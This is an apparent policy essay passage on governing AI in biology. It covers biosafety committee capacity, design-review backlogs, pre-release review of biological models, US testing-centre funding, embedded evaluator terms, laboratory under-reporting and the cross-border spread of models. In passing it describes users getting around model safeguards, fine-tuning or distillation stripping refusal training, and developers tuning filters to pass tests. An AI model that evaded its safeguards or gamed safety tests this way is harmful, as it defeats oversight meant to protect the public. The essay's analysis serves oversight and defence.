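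Masisi and colleagues attribute this to the age of the oversight systems rather than to institutional failure. Most of the systems date from before AI became an integral part of biological research, and their rules suit the physical risks they were written for. This explanation is fair, and the gap isn't unique to Africa. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports that no legally binding requirements or standard frameworks exist anywhere for reducing misuse of biological AI models. But the age of the rules doesn't explain why the gap persists. Nigeria amended its biosafety law in 2019 to cover gene editing and synthetic biology, so legislatures can extend an old mandate when they want to.

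A document review shows what a body is required to do, which may differ from what it does. Kenya's authority may already ask applicants about AI without a rule requiring it, and a committee with a new AI clause may ignore the clause. An evaluator would have to read case files or sit in on meetings to learn what a body does in practice.

The shortages of qualified people that the review describes may matter more than the missing clauses. Certified biosafety professionals are scarce in the region, many laboratories fill the role with part-time or informally trained staff, and few people can assess both advanced molecular biology and AI. Writing the rules also takes expertise, and South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after concerns about the integrity of the supporting evidence.

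Masisi and colleagues want existing bodies to oversee AI use, without new regulators. Committees would add a question about AI use to their application forms, approve low-risk work with little extra burden, and examine more closely projects that combine regulated pathogens with advanced design systems. This is sensible and would take little effort, but a yes-or-no question would soon be useless because nearly every applicant will answer yes. It would be better to ask which design choices came from a model, how confident the model was and who checked them. In the enzyme project, the committee would then have learned of the design tool's low confidence, provided the group had to update its form when the design changed.

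### When designs arrive faster than reviews

*Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* (Wang, Huot and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation bottleneck", citing Pannu and colleagues. AI tools can generate new protein sequences, but nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, especially whether it will be harmful. Finding out may require making something dangerous, as with doubtful DNA orders. Text from a chatbot is easier to assess because an expert can read it.

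The speed of automated platforms makes this worse. They can test thousands of variants a day, and one completed several rounds of enzyme improvement in ten days, work that could take many months by traditional methods. According to Greenbaum, the bottleneck is that sequences are generated and optimised far faster than anyone can assess them for danger.

Suppose an automated laboratory produces 1,000 designs a day and its reviewers can assess 20. After t days, the backlog is

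backlog = (1,000 − 20) × t

After 30 days, 29,400 designs are waiting, and the reviewers would need another 1,470 days to clear them even if no new ones arrived. Doubling the number of reviewers only slows the backlog's growth from 980 designs a day to 960.

Committees approve projects rather than individual designs, and the laboratory then makes many designs under each approval. A workable system would let designs within agreed limits go ahead and send only the exceptions to a person. If 1% of 1,000 designs a day are exceptions, that is 10 a day, which the reviewers can handle.

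But safety now depends on the rule that sorts the designs. If one design in 10,000 is hazardous and the rule lets through 20% of those, the laboratory will make an unreviewed hazardous protein about once every 50 days. The 20% is invented, and a real figure would be hard to get because finding out which of the designs let through were hazardous could mean making them. Hiring can therefore fix only part of the bottleneck, which comes from a lack of knowledge as well as a lack of staff.

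Ordinary committees can also get into trouble well before they are overloaded. If proposals arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review, a standard result for a single queue gives the average time from submission to decision as

W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of proposals the committee can review in a month and λ is the number that arrive. With a capacity of 10, a committee that receives 8 a month takes half a month on average. If AI helps researchers to write more proposals and 9.5 arrive, the average rises to two months. A 19% increase in work has quadrupled the wait. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit.

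An evaluator should ask how close a committee is to capacity, since an acceptable average wait this year may not last. Reviewers under pressure can also keep waiting times short by reading less carefully, so it is worth comparing the length and content of their comments before and after the workload grew.

### Reviewing a model before anyone builds it

One way round the bottleneck is to review the design tool once, before it exists, instead of reviewing everything it produces. Hanke and colleagues propose this for biological AI models. Their process has five parts:

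1. A trigger decides whether a model needs review. Either its developers can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, such as predicting how to make a pathogen more transmissible, or they plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data.
2. A risk review considers how severe and general the capabilities are, how sensitive the data is, whether the model would go beyond existing open ones, and how freely people could get it.
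3. A benefit review asks for a clear public health use, and whether a less risky approach would achieve much the same.
4. Reviewers combine the two into an overall judgement.
5. They recommend safeguards in proportion to the risk.

Early review is more feasible for biological models than for chatbots. Developers often build a biological model for one purpose, so they know in advance what it should be able to do, whereas a general-purpose model develops dangerous abilities that nobody intended. Early review also gives developers more options, because they can no longer exclude sensitive data from the training set once training is over. Few developers currently take precautions at any stage. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse.

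Suppose a university group applies for a grant to build a model that predicts how a virus might evolve, so that vaccine makers can prepare. The funder could make the grant conditional on the group offering the model only through managed access if it performs above an agreed level in tests. The group would know this from the start and could budget for it. As a last resort, reviewers could recommend against building the model.

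Hanke and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with their proposal. Experts may disagree about what a developer can "reasonably" expect. The reviews need people who understand AI, biosecurity and national security, and such people are very scarce. In a university, the lead researcher would have to flag the project, even though a review would delay their own work. Boards that are already overworked could end up doing all their reviews worse. The proposal includes at least two independent reviewers for each case and an anonymised register of past decisions, but it has no scoring system yet and would begin as voluntary.

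AI agents are a further problem because they can rebuild biological tools from published papers, as SecureBio found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and someone can use them to do this without applying for a grant or consulting a board. The triggers for review are also aimed at pandemics, so a tool for designing industrial enzymes would probably never be reviewed, and the committee would still have to deal with any accidents. Early review is still worth trying because it should apply to only a small share of models, and because funders already read proposals before they pay.

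A 2024 US federal policy recommended voluntary review of computational models that could directly enable the design of dangerous agents. In May 2025, an executive order directed officials to revise or replace the policy. The new version had still not appeared when Hanke and colleagues published their proposal in June 2026.

### The United States in 2026

Oversight is weak in the United States despite the country's wealth. The main government body for testing AI models is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

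Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received $1.85 billion, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), so the centre's share is about half of one percent. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so the full $10 million would pay for only five such trials, and the centre also covers subjects other than biology.

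The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the centre has about $15 million available in 2026, counting half of a two-year loan, and that even a limited version of it needs $26 million a year. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

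The centre may get more money, but its duties may grow too. NIST's *budget updates and discussion* (2026) includes a plan to expand the centre's work from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, slightly above IFP's minimum. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* (2025), a report by the think tank CSIS, recommends funding the centre in proportion to its responsibilities and also giving it a new one, testing the most advanced biological design tools.

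Money would not solve all of the centre's problems. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By 8 November, the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. That request bears on the centre's independence, and the halt in publishing means outsiders can no longer judge its expertise from its published work.

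The government can stop a model, and it did so in June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that, three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

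SecureBio describes the decision as improvised. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards and reach the model's hacking abilities, and they raised the concern in informal talks instead of through an established process. The department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company took it offline worldwide. When the department lifted the restrictions, it kept the right to reimpose them.

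By the measures in the table, the government had power and speed but a weak mandate. It relied on export law, and according to Lawfare, an executive order from the same month called for a voluntary testing framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. SecureBio's main complaint is that officials had almost nothing to help them make such a decision deliberately and explain it. Although SecureBio develops the kind of tests it wants the government to use, its complaint seems right. Without a stated standard, a company can't know what to fix, and nobody else can tell whether the restriction was justified or whether the problem had gone away by July.

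Improvising has some merit. If officials believed that a dangerous ability was exposed, it was reasonable to act within hours, and the restriction was reversible, since it ended after 19 days. The same approach would probably work less well for a biological danger, which SecureBio expects to emerge gradually, without a single clear threshold. *The time window before biological AI spreads* estimates that assessing a model's biological risks may take weeks or months, whereas the voluntary framework would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Officials may therefore have to act before the assessment is finished. They could agree in advance on who decides, which early results would justify a temporary restriction, and what evidence would justify lifting it.

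### Do capacity scores reward paperwork?

Scoring institutions on their laws, committees and trained officers gives them a reason to produce more of these, even if safety doesn't improve. The rise in Burkina Faso's checklist score could reflect better practice, better documentation or both, and a laboratory can appoint a biosafety officer without becoming much safer. Scores can also underrate a small authority that has little on file but whose one inspector knows every laboratory in the country. National resilience indicators have the same weakness.

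Documents still matter, because a laboratory can turn away an inspector who has no legal right of entry. Documents are also quick to check, so an evaluator can start with them and then use drills, audits and incident records to find out whether the oversight body has the capacity they describe.

A biosafety committee could review a mock proposal as a drill. In the proposal, an AI tool has altered a harmless protein and reported low confidence, but the confidence score appears only in an appendix. The chair knows it is a test, but the reviewers do not. The evaluator records whether anyone notices the low score, what they ask and how long they take. Someone could test the power to stop work by ordering a halt to an automated run of harmless samples on a Friday evening and timing how long the robots keep going. A testing institute could receive a model with a deliberately hidden, harmless ability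 and try to find that ability in the time the institute would have before a real release.

Drills can show that an oversight system works badly more easily than they can show that it works well. If a committee catches the problem in eight of ten mock proposals, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If it catches none, that is strong evidence that it usually misses such problems. People also learn to recognise drills, so the scenarios have to change.

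In an audit, the evaluator picks approved projects at random and compares each approved plan with what the laboratory is doing. Masisi and colleagues suggest using purchasing patterns, along with biosafety reviews and incident reports, to keep policy up to date. An auditor could use purchases more directly by matching a university's DNA orders with its approved projects. An order that matches no project points to work the committee never saw. This check would have revealed the altered sequence in the enzyme project, but only after the supplier had shipped it.

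Incident records are the hardest of the three to interpret. A rise in reports can mean more accidents or more honest reporting, and a busy laboratory that has recorded no near misses in a year is probably not reporting them. Evaluators can compare the reports with evidence produced for other reasons. If a laboratory has restocked its spill kits six times but recorded two spills, the records are incomplete. Evaluators can also follow up on a few reports to see whether anyone changed a procedure as a result.

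Small institutions may not have time for all this. A national authority with three inspectors can't spend a month on drills without neglecting its inspections. In that case, the evaluator should test only the part of the table that looks weakest.

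## Examining the incentives of developers, evaluators and laboratories

An authority with three inspectors has to rely mostly on what others tell it. Developers report their models' test results, evaluators report what they found when they examined a developer, and laboratories report their own accidents. All of them have reasons to leave things out. Anyone judging such a report can ask three questions about the organisation behind it.

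| | What does it gain by finding a problem? | What does it lose by reporting one? | Who would notice silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Time to fix it before an attacker finds it | A delayed launch, the cost of new safeguards, bad publicity | Outside testers, if they have enough access |
| Evaluator | A reputation for rigour | Possibly its access or its next contract | Other evaluators, if they test the same model |
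| Laboratory | A chance to prevent a worse accident | Working time, standing with funders, perhaps a permit | Colleagues who saw it happen |

The last two questions are linked. Let R be the cost of reporting a problem, P the penalty for hiding it, and q the chance that someone finds out. A person who cared only about these costs would report when

R < q × P

If a laboratory loses two weeks of work by reporting a spill, and an unreported spill has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty for not reporting has to exceed 40 weeks of work to make reporting the better choice. If the chance of discovery rises to 25%, the threshold falls to eight weeks. Most people are less calculating than this, and many report problems because they think it is right. But severe penalties do little when nobody would notice a failure to report. Looking for problems also matters, because an organisation that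 never looks has nothing to report.

The table lists reasons to expect certain behaviour, not evidence that anyone behaved that way. Evidence comes from comparing a report with another record that the report's author did not control or did not expect outsiders to see.

### Developers choose what to test and what to publish

Such a comparison exists for one developer, though not on biology. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, and METR read both the public and the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied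 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public version sounded more certain than the private one, in the direction that suited the company. The difference is documented, but the motive for it is not. Both statements could be true, and caveats often disappear when someone shortens a long document. A longer series of summaries would be more informative. If a company's summaries erred in either direction at random, six in a row would all favour the company less than 2% of the time.

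### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act limits how far a developer can avoid looking for biological risk. CMS's *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025) dates the start of the Act's duties for general-purpose models to 2 August 2025. Developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce biological risks, and the Commission can fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

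A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe it, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* site, as one way to comply with some of the Act's duties. Signatories accept that they should assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, not only before release. However, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that doesn't sign must comply in another way, and the Commission draws on the Code to judge whether that way is adequate.

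GovAI's October 2026 report on biological risk under the Act finds that these rules still leave developers considerable discretion, which causes three problems for the EU's AI Office, the body that supervises them.

The first is that results are hard to compare, because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The choice of baseline alone can change how large an improvement appears. Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of tasks with the internet, 18% with last year's model and 20% with a new one. The developer could truthfully write that its new model doubles novices' success compared with the internet, or that it adds two percentage points compared with last year's model. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. If the Office adopted this format, it would go further than the voluntary STREAM reporting standard.

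Developers also test managed-access versions less consistently. One likely reason is that few outsiders ever use them, so few would notice a missing test.

The third problem is that the AI Office can see little of how developers monitor, escalate and respond to biological findings before or after release. GovAI wants set procedures for this, including incident reports, and a specified response for each capability threshold. If a company has promised to add a particular filter when a model exceeds a particular score, outsiders can check whether it did. But the promise also makes crossing the threshold more burdensome, which gives the company a reason to set the threshold high or choose a test on which its model scores low. The AI Office should therefore review the threshold and the test together with the response.

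GovAI makes nine recommendations, some of which need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code. It found gaps in the rules and inconsistent practice, but did not show that any developer chose a weak test on purpose.

A developer of specialised biological models may be able to avoid these duties. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI is slipping through Europe's AI law for now* explains that the Commission's guidelines define general-purpose models partly by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²³ operations. The guidelines focus mainly on models that generate language or several kinds of media, which, as CMS points out, could leave biological models unaddressed. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds the Act's wording ambiguous but concludes that the duties ought to apply to ESM3, a biological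 model that designs proteins. Until the ambiguity is resolved, companies have a reason to describe their biological models as narrow.

### Evaluators need the developer's permission

Outside evaluators are supposed to notice what developers leave out, but they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them in. Under its published principles, SecureBio, which tests models for several developers, asks for versions without safety filters or safety training and states publicly when its access was too limited to judge something. Developers may flag confidential business information for removal but may not hide poor performance. SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody can quote its findings out of context.

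Two developers went further and announced embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gives a METR team "employee-like access" and names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's pilots examine whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether monitoring works. Although none is about biology, their terms matter here because biological evaluators will probably have to negotiate similar ones.

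Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms for OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) summarises the main conditions for Anthropic.

| | SecureBio's principles | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Some companies cover costs; payment never depends on results | METR lives on donations, though AI companies supply model access and usage credits | None, but OpenAI pays for computing and workspace |
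| Access | Asks for versions with and without safeguards | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access |
| Redactions | Confidential business information and hazardous detail | Set categories, but Anthropic decides what falls within them | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Limits on findings | Developers cannot remove unfavourable results | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI keeps internal |

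The first column lists rules that an evaluator set for itself, while the other two describe deals with a company. SecureBio can decline work on worse terms, but only by giving up access to the model.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also spoke of employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

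### Redactions, delays and divided loyalties

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove anything non-public from that assessment, and its stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning.

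Redaction is harder to judge in biology because some details are too dangerous to publish, and outside readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage was hazardous or embarrassing. SecureBio reduces this problem by basing redactions on BioTIER's list of questions that models should refuse, or on advice from academics, civil society and governments. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than having no complete copy anywhere, but a government institute would be a better recipient because the committee belongs to the organisation being assessed.

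Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. If a biological evaluator accepted the same clause and a company held a model back because of the evaluator's results, the public would learn nothing about the model that caused the most concern.

Apollo Research has a different restriction. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but if an OpenAI biologist says that nobody tested the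 managed-access version, there may be no document to confirm it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Some delay is defensible, because immediately publishing a way around a biological filter would help attackers. But a delay without an end date rewards a developer for fixing things slowly. A fixed date would remove that reward, and on that date the evaluator could disclose that the flaw existed without explaining how to exploit it.

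Critics also doubt that evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and notes that its shared offices also host some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has since published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic, including that a warning threshold may have been crossed earlier than the company reported. This is good evidence that the ties don't prevent criticism, but it can't show whether they soften it. Gyges's point about access still stands, because the possibility of losing access can influence evaluators even if nobody threatens to end it.

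Funding creates similar problems. METR avoids the most obvious one by relying on donations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology.

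Public funding reduces evaluators' dependence on developers but has its own conflicts. SecureBio (2026) announced that the EU's AI Office had chosen a consortium that includes SecureBio and GovAI to develop biological threat evaluations. GovAI therefore advises the Office to require more and better evaluations while belonging to a consortium that the Office pays to produce them. Its arguments may still be right, but readers should know about the contract.

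Evaluators also have security incidents to report. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available AI models in March and had tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. It described both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. The disclosure came three to five months after the incidents, but it was detailed. METR had little to fear from disclosing them, while a laboratory that reports a near miss with a pathogen usually has more at stake.

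### Why laboratories under-report

Published counts of laboratory accidents are implausibly low. In a 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe*, Blacksell and colleagues searched journals and news reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 people worldwide who had caught an infection in a laboratory, or about 14 a year. Half of the 309 had the same type of *Salmonella*. The team also found 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories. They warned that relying on public reports biases the results and called for a formal global reporting system.

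To count unreported accidents, researchers have to ask people directly. Makary and colleagues did this for needle injuries in a 2007 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They surveyed 699 surgeons in training, most of whom had injured themselves with a needle. About half of those injured had not reported their most recent injury to the hospital's health service, most often because they lacked time. The surgeons had a strong personal reason to report, since prompt treatment can prevent some infections. A laboratory worker who spills a culture and feels fine has less reason. Near misses are even easier to keep quiet, because nobody falls ill and often nobody else saw them.

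Institutions can also stay silent. In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in a laboratory. The university did not report the infection to federal authorities, although the law required it to. The case became public in 2007 only because a small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, had requested the university's records. The government then suspended the university's work with the most dangerous pathogens, and the university paid a $1 million fine. Outsiders could demand these records because Texas A&M is a public university. They generally have no such right with private companies, so q in the formula is smaller for those companies.

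An evaluator can estimate how much a laboratory leaves out if two separate records exist. Suppose the incident log has 12 entries for the year, the occupational health clinic has 10, and four incidents appear in both. If the two records are independent, then

total incidents ≈ (12 × 10) ÷ 4 = 30

so the log contains about 40% of them. Serious incidents are more likely to appear in both records, which makes the estimate too low, so the log is probably even less complete than that.

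### How AI may add to the pressure

The effect of AI on accident reporting is still mostly a matter of inference. AI could plausibly increase the amount of work a laboratory loses when it stops to investigate an accident. A three-day investigation would take up about a tenth of a round for a group that runs one round of experiments a month, but one and a half rounds for an automated laboratory that finishes a round every two days. The laboratory's managers will be more aware of the lost time if a competitor uses the same tools. Staff may also hesitate to report an accident that began with advice from a chatbot they were not supposed to use.

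Automation could also make it harder to leave problems unreported. Robots and agents keep detailed logs, so an unusual temperature or a repeated step is recorded even if no one mentions it. This makes discovery more likely only if someone outside the team reads the logs. No known study has compared a laboratory's reporting before and after it adopted AI, although the two-record method would suit such a study well.

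A change for the worse in an organisation's incentives would be hard to detect under European law. Terren notes that the AI Act does not systematically examine the aims of organisations that use AI. Their duties are mostly procedural, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight. A laboratory could meet these duties while paying its staff bonuses for speed.

### Remedies and their side effects

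GovAI has proposed a registry of incidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology, but people will report to it only if doing so is easy and safe. Aviation offers a model. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others in the United States and removed their names. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not if it involved a crime or an accident. It also helps that NASA cannot punish pilots. A biological registry should likewise be separate from the body that grants laboratory permits.

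Anonymity is harder to achieve in biology, because only a few laboratories may work with a given pathogen and colleagues can guess which one filed a report. Removing more detail protects the reporter but makes the report less useful to others. Immunity could also let a careless laboratory report the same fault every month and never repair it, so the protection should lapse when a known problem recurs. The registry should publish totals by type of incident rather than by laboratory, because counts for each laboratory would make the most honest ones look the most dangerous.

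Individual staff need protection as well, because reporting a problem can help the laboratory but may harm the person who reports it. A doctoral student, for example, depends on the group leader for a reference. An outside contact helps, although in a group of four everyone will know who called. Some complaints will also be mistaken or malicious, and someone has to spend time checking them.

Insurance could encourage safer work, but if premiums rise after every report, laboratories will report less. Insurers could instead base premiums on inspections and offer a discount for a well-kept near-miss log. Insurers also have little financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit. If a policy pays out at most $10 million and a release causes $1 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss. Insurance is therefore better suited to ordinary accidents than to catastrophes.

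Funders have more direct influence. The US National Institutes of Health has long required institutions that receive its money for genetic engineering research to report significant accidents, usually within 30 days. This condition doesn't apply to companies that rely on private investment, which probably include many of the newer automated laboratories. It also works only if the funder punishes failure to report and not the accident itself. If a funder cuts off a laboratory after an honest report, it raises R for every other laboratory it supports.

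The equivalent remedy for developers is a common way to test safeguards. Sudarshan and Righetti's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work, how they compare or how they should strengthen as models improve. If every developer ran the same tests, a missing result would be obvious, but developers would also train their filters to pass. SecureBio guards against this in its own evaluations by keeping some tasks entirely private, giving developers only overall scores, and checking whether models do worse on the private tasks.

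A standard can also come too early. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because nobody has settled how to measure the risks auditors would check. She is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI. Testing for biological risks is further along, but researchers still disagree about whether strict filters stop attackers or mainly obstruct scientists. For now, regulators could set what developers must disclose about their safeguard tests and leave the tests open to revision.

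## Assessing countries and the spread of AI across borders

Disclosure rules apply to developers in one jurisdiction, but people use their models almost everywhere. A laboratory in Brisbane might plan an experiment with an American chatbot, interpret the results with a Chinese open-weight model, and order its DNA from a supplier in a third country. To judge the risk in Australia, an evaluator needs to know how AI capabilities reach the country, which safeguards come with them, and how well the country could prevent or cope with any harm.

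### How capabilities cross borders

AI capabilities spread between countries by at least five routes.

| Route | What reaches the other country | What happens to the developer's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Answers from a model that stays on the developer's computers | They stay in force, and the developer can tighten them or close an account |
| Downloadable weights | The model itself | Refusal training comes with the model, but users can remove it; account checks and outer filters stay behind |
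| Distillation | Abilities that another developer has copied into a new model | The new developer decides whether to rebuild them |
| Specialised biological tools | Software that designs proteins or other molecules | Most of these tools never had any |
| Remote laboratories | Experimental results, or physical samples | The laboratory's own checks apply, under the law of the country where it operates |

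The developer of a hosted service keeps the most control over it, including the power to withdraw it. In June 2026, users outside the United States lost access to two models when Anthropic took them offline worldwide. The developer's safeguards may still be a poor fit for other countries. Developers test mostly in English, so a local evaluator should rerun a sample of tests in the languages that laboratory staff use.

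Downloadable weights spread quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main repository, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Licences give little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning a model (training it further) for an innocent purpose may erode its safety training. Standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own protocols could get an assistant that no longer warns staff about containment.

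In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model to train smaller models that anyone could download. If the outputs a developer collects are mostly answers about mathematics and biology, the new model may gain much of the original's knowledge without learning when to refuse.

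National rules don't make up for these gaps. When Özcan and colleagues compared them in July 2025, the European Union had the most developed rules for open-weight models. China's rules dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and neither the United States nor Britain had a binding framework for such models. So one company could publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another company considered too dangerous to release.

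### Why limits on models may weaken

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides responses to AI risk into two groups. The first includes measures such as refusal training, filters and staged release, which change which capabilities exist or who can get them. The second, adaptation, takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the resulting harm. The distinction comes from climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

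Bernardi and colleagues' argument for adaptation starts with cost. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. Mosaic's offer is weak evidence for a general rate, but costs have clearly been falling. A regulator controlling a fixed level of capability would have to supervise ever smaller companies and eventually, perhaps, individuals, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Limiting only the most advanced models would remain feasible for longer, but older capabilities would continue to spread.

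Safeguards also fail because some developers leave them out, users remove them, and model weights leak. Meta's first Llama model appeared online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request. Safeguards that work also obstruct students and doctors.

Adaptation can act at three later points. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence stops that use from causing an initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues apply this scheme to elections, cyberattacks and AI decision-makers, but it also fits laboratory accidents. Suppose a beginner follows a chatbot's bad advice while trying to grow a pathogen. A supplier could prevent the attempt by refusing to sell the organism to an uncertified laboratory (avoidance). If the beginner spills the culture, a sealed cabinet could contain it (defence). If the cabinet fails, a local clinic could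 recognise the infection and trace the beginner's contacts (remedy). None of these measures requires knowing which model gave the advice, so they work equally well for a hosted chatbot and an unmonitored copy on a laptop.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. They define resilience as the capacity to complete this cycle. Societies have to repeat it as AI capabilities change, and completing it can take a long time. For example, societies took decades to act on smoking after they understood the harm.

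### The case for still limiting access

Falling costs show that limits on AI's spread are temporary, but they can still be valuable. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend staged release, and want defenders to use the most advanced models before equivalent ones become widely available. An essay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's series *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* predicts "constant erosion" of any attempt to stop AI from spreading, but accepts that modest measures could give defenders time to prepare.

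How much a delay helps depends on what people do with it. Suppose a country needs 18 months to ensure that sellers screen every DNA order. If a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone today, the country is exposed for 18 months. If managed access holds the capability back for 12 months and the country starts work at once, it is exposed for six months. If it wastes the 12 months, it is still exposed for 18 months, starting a year later. A delay of about 12 months is plausible. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

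Countries also adapt at very different speeds. A rich country can stockpile vaccines and hire inspectors, while the second laboratory in the opening example has no biosafety officer. A limit at the source protects both countries, including from each other, since an outbreak in the less prepared country can spread to the better prepared one. This seems the strongest reason not to rely on adaptation alone.

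Limits on access also burden some researchers more than others. A researcher at a small institute in a poor country may find it hardest to satisfy a managed-access check designed around well-known universities. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. This makes sense for the few capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. It would do less to prevent accidents, many of which will come from ordinary questions that no developer would think of restricting. Dealing with those accidents will depend mostly on adaptation.

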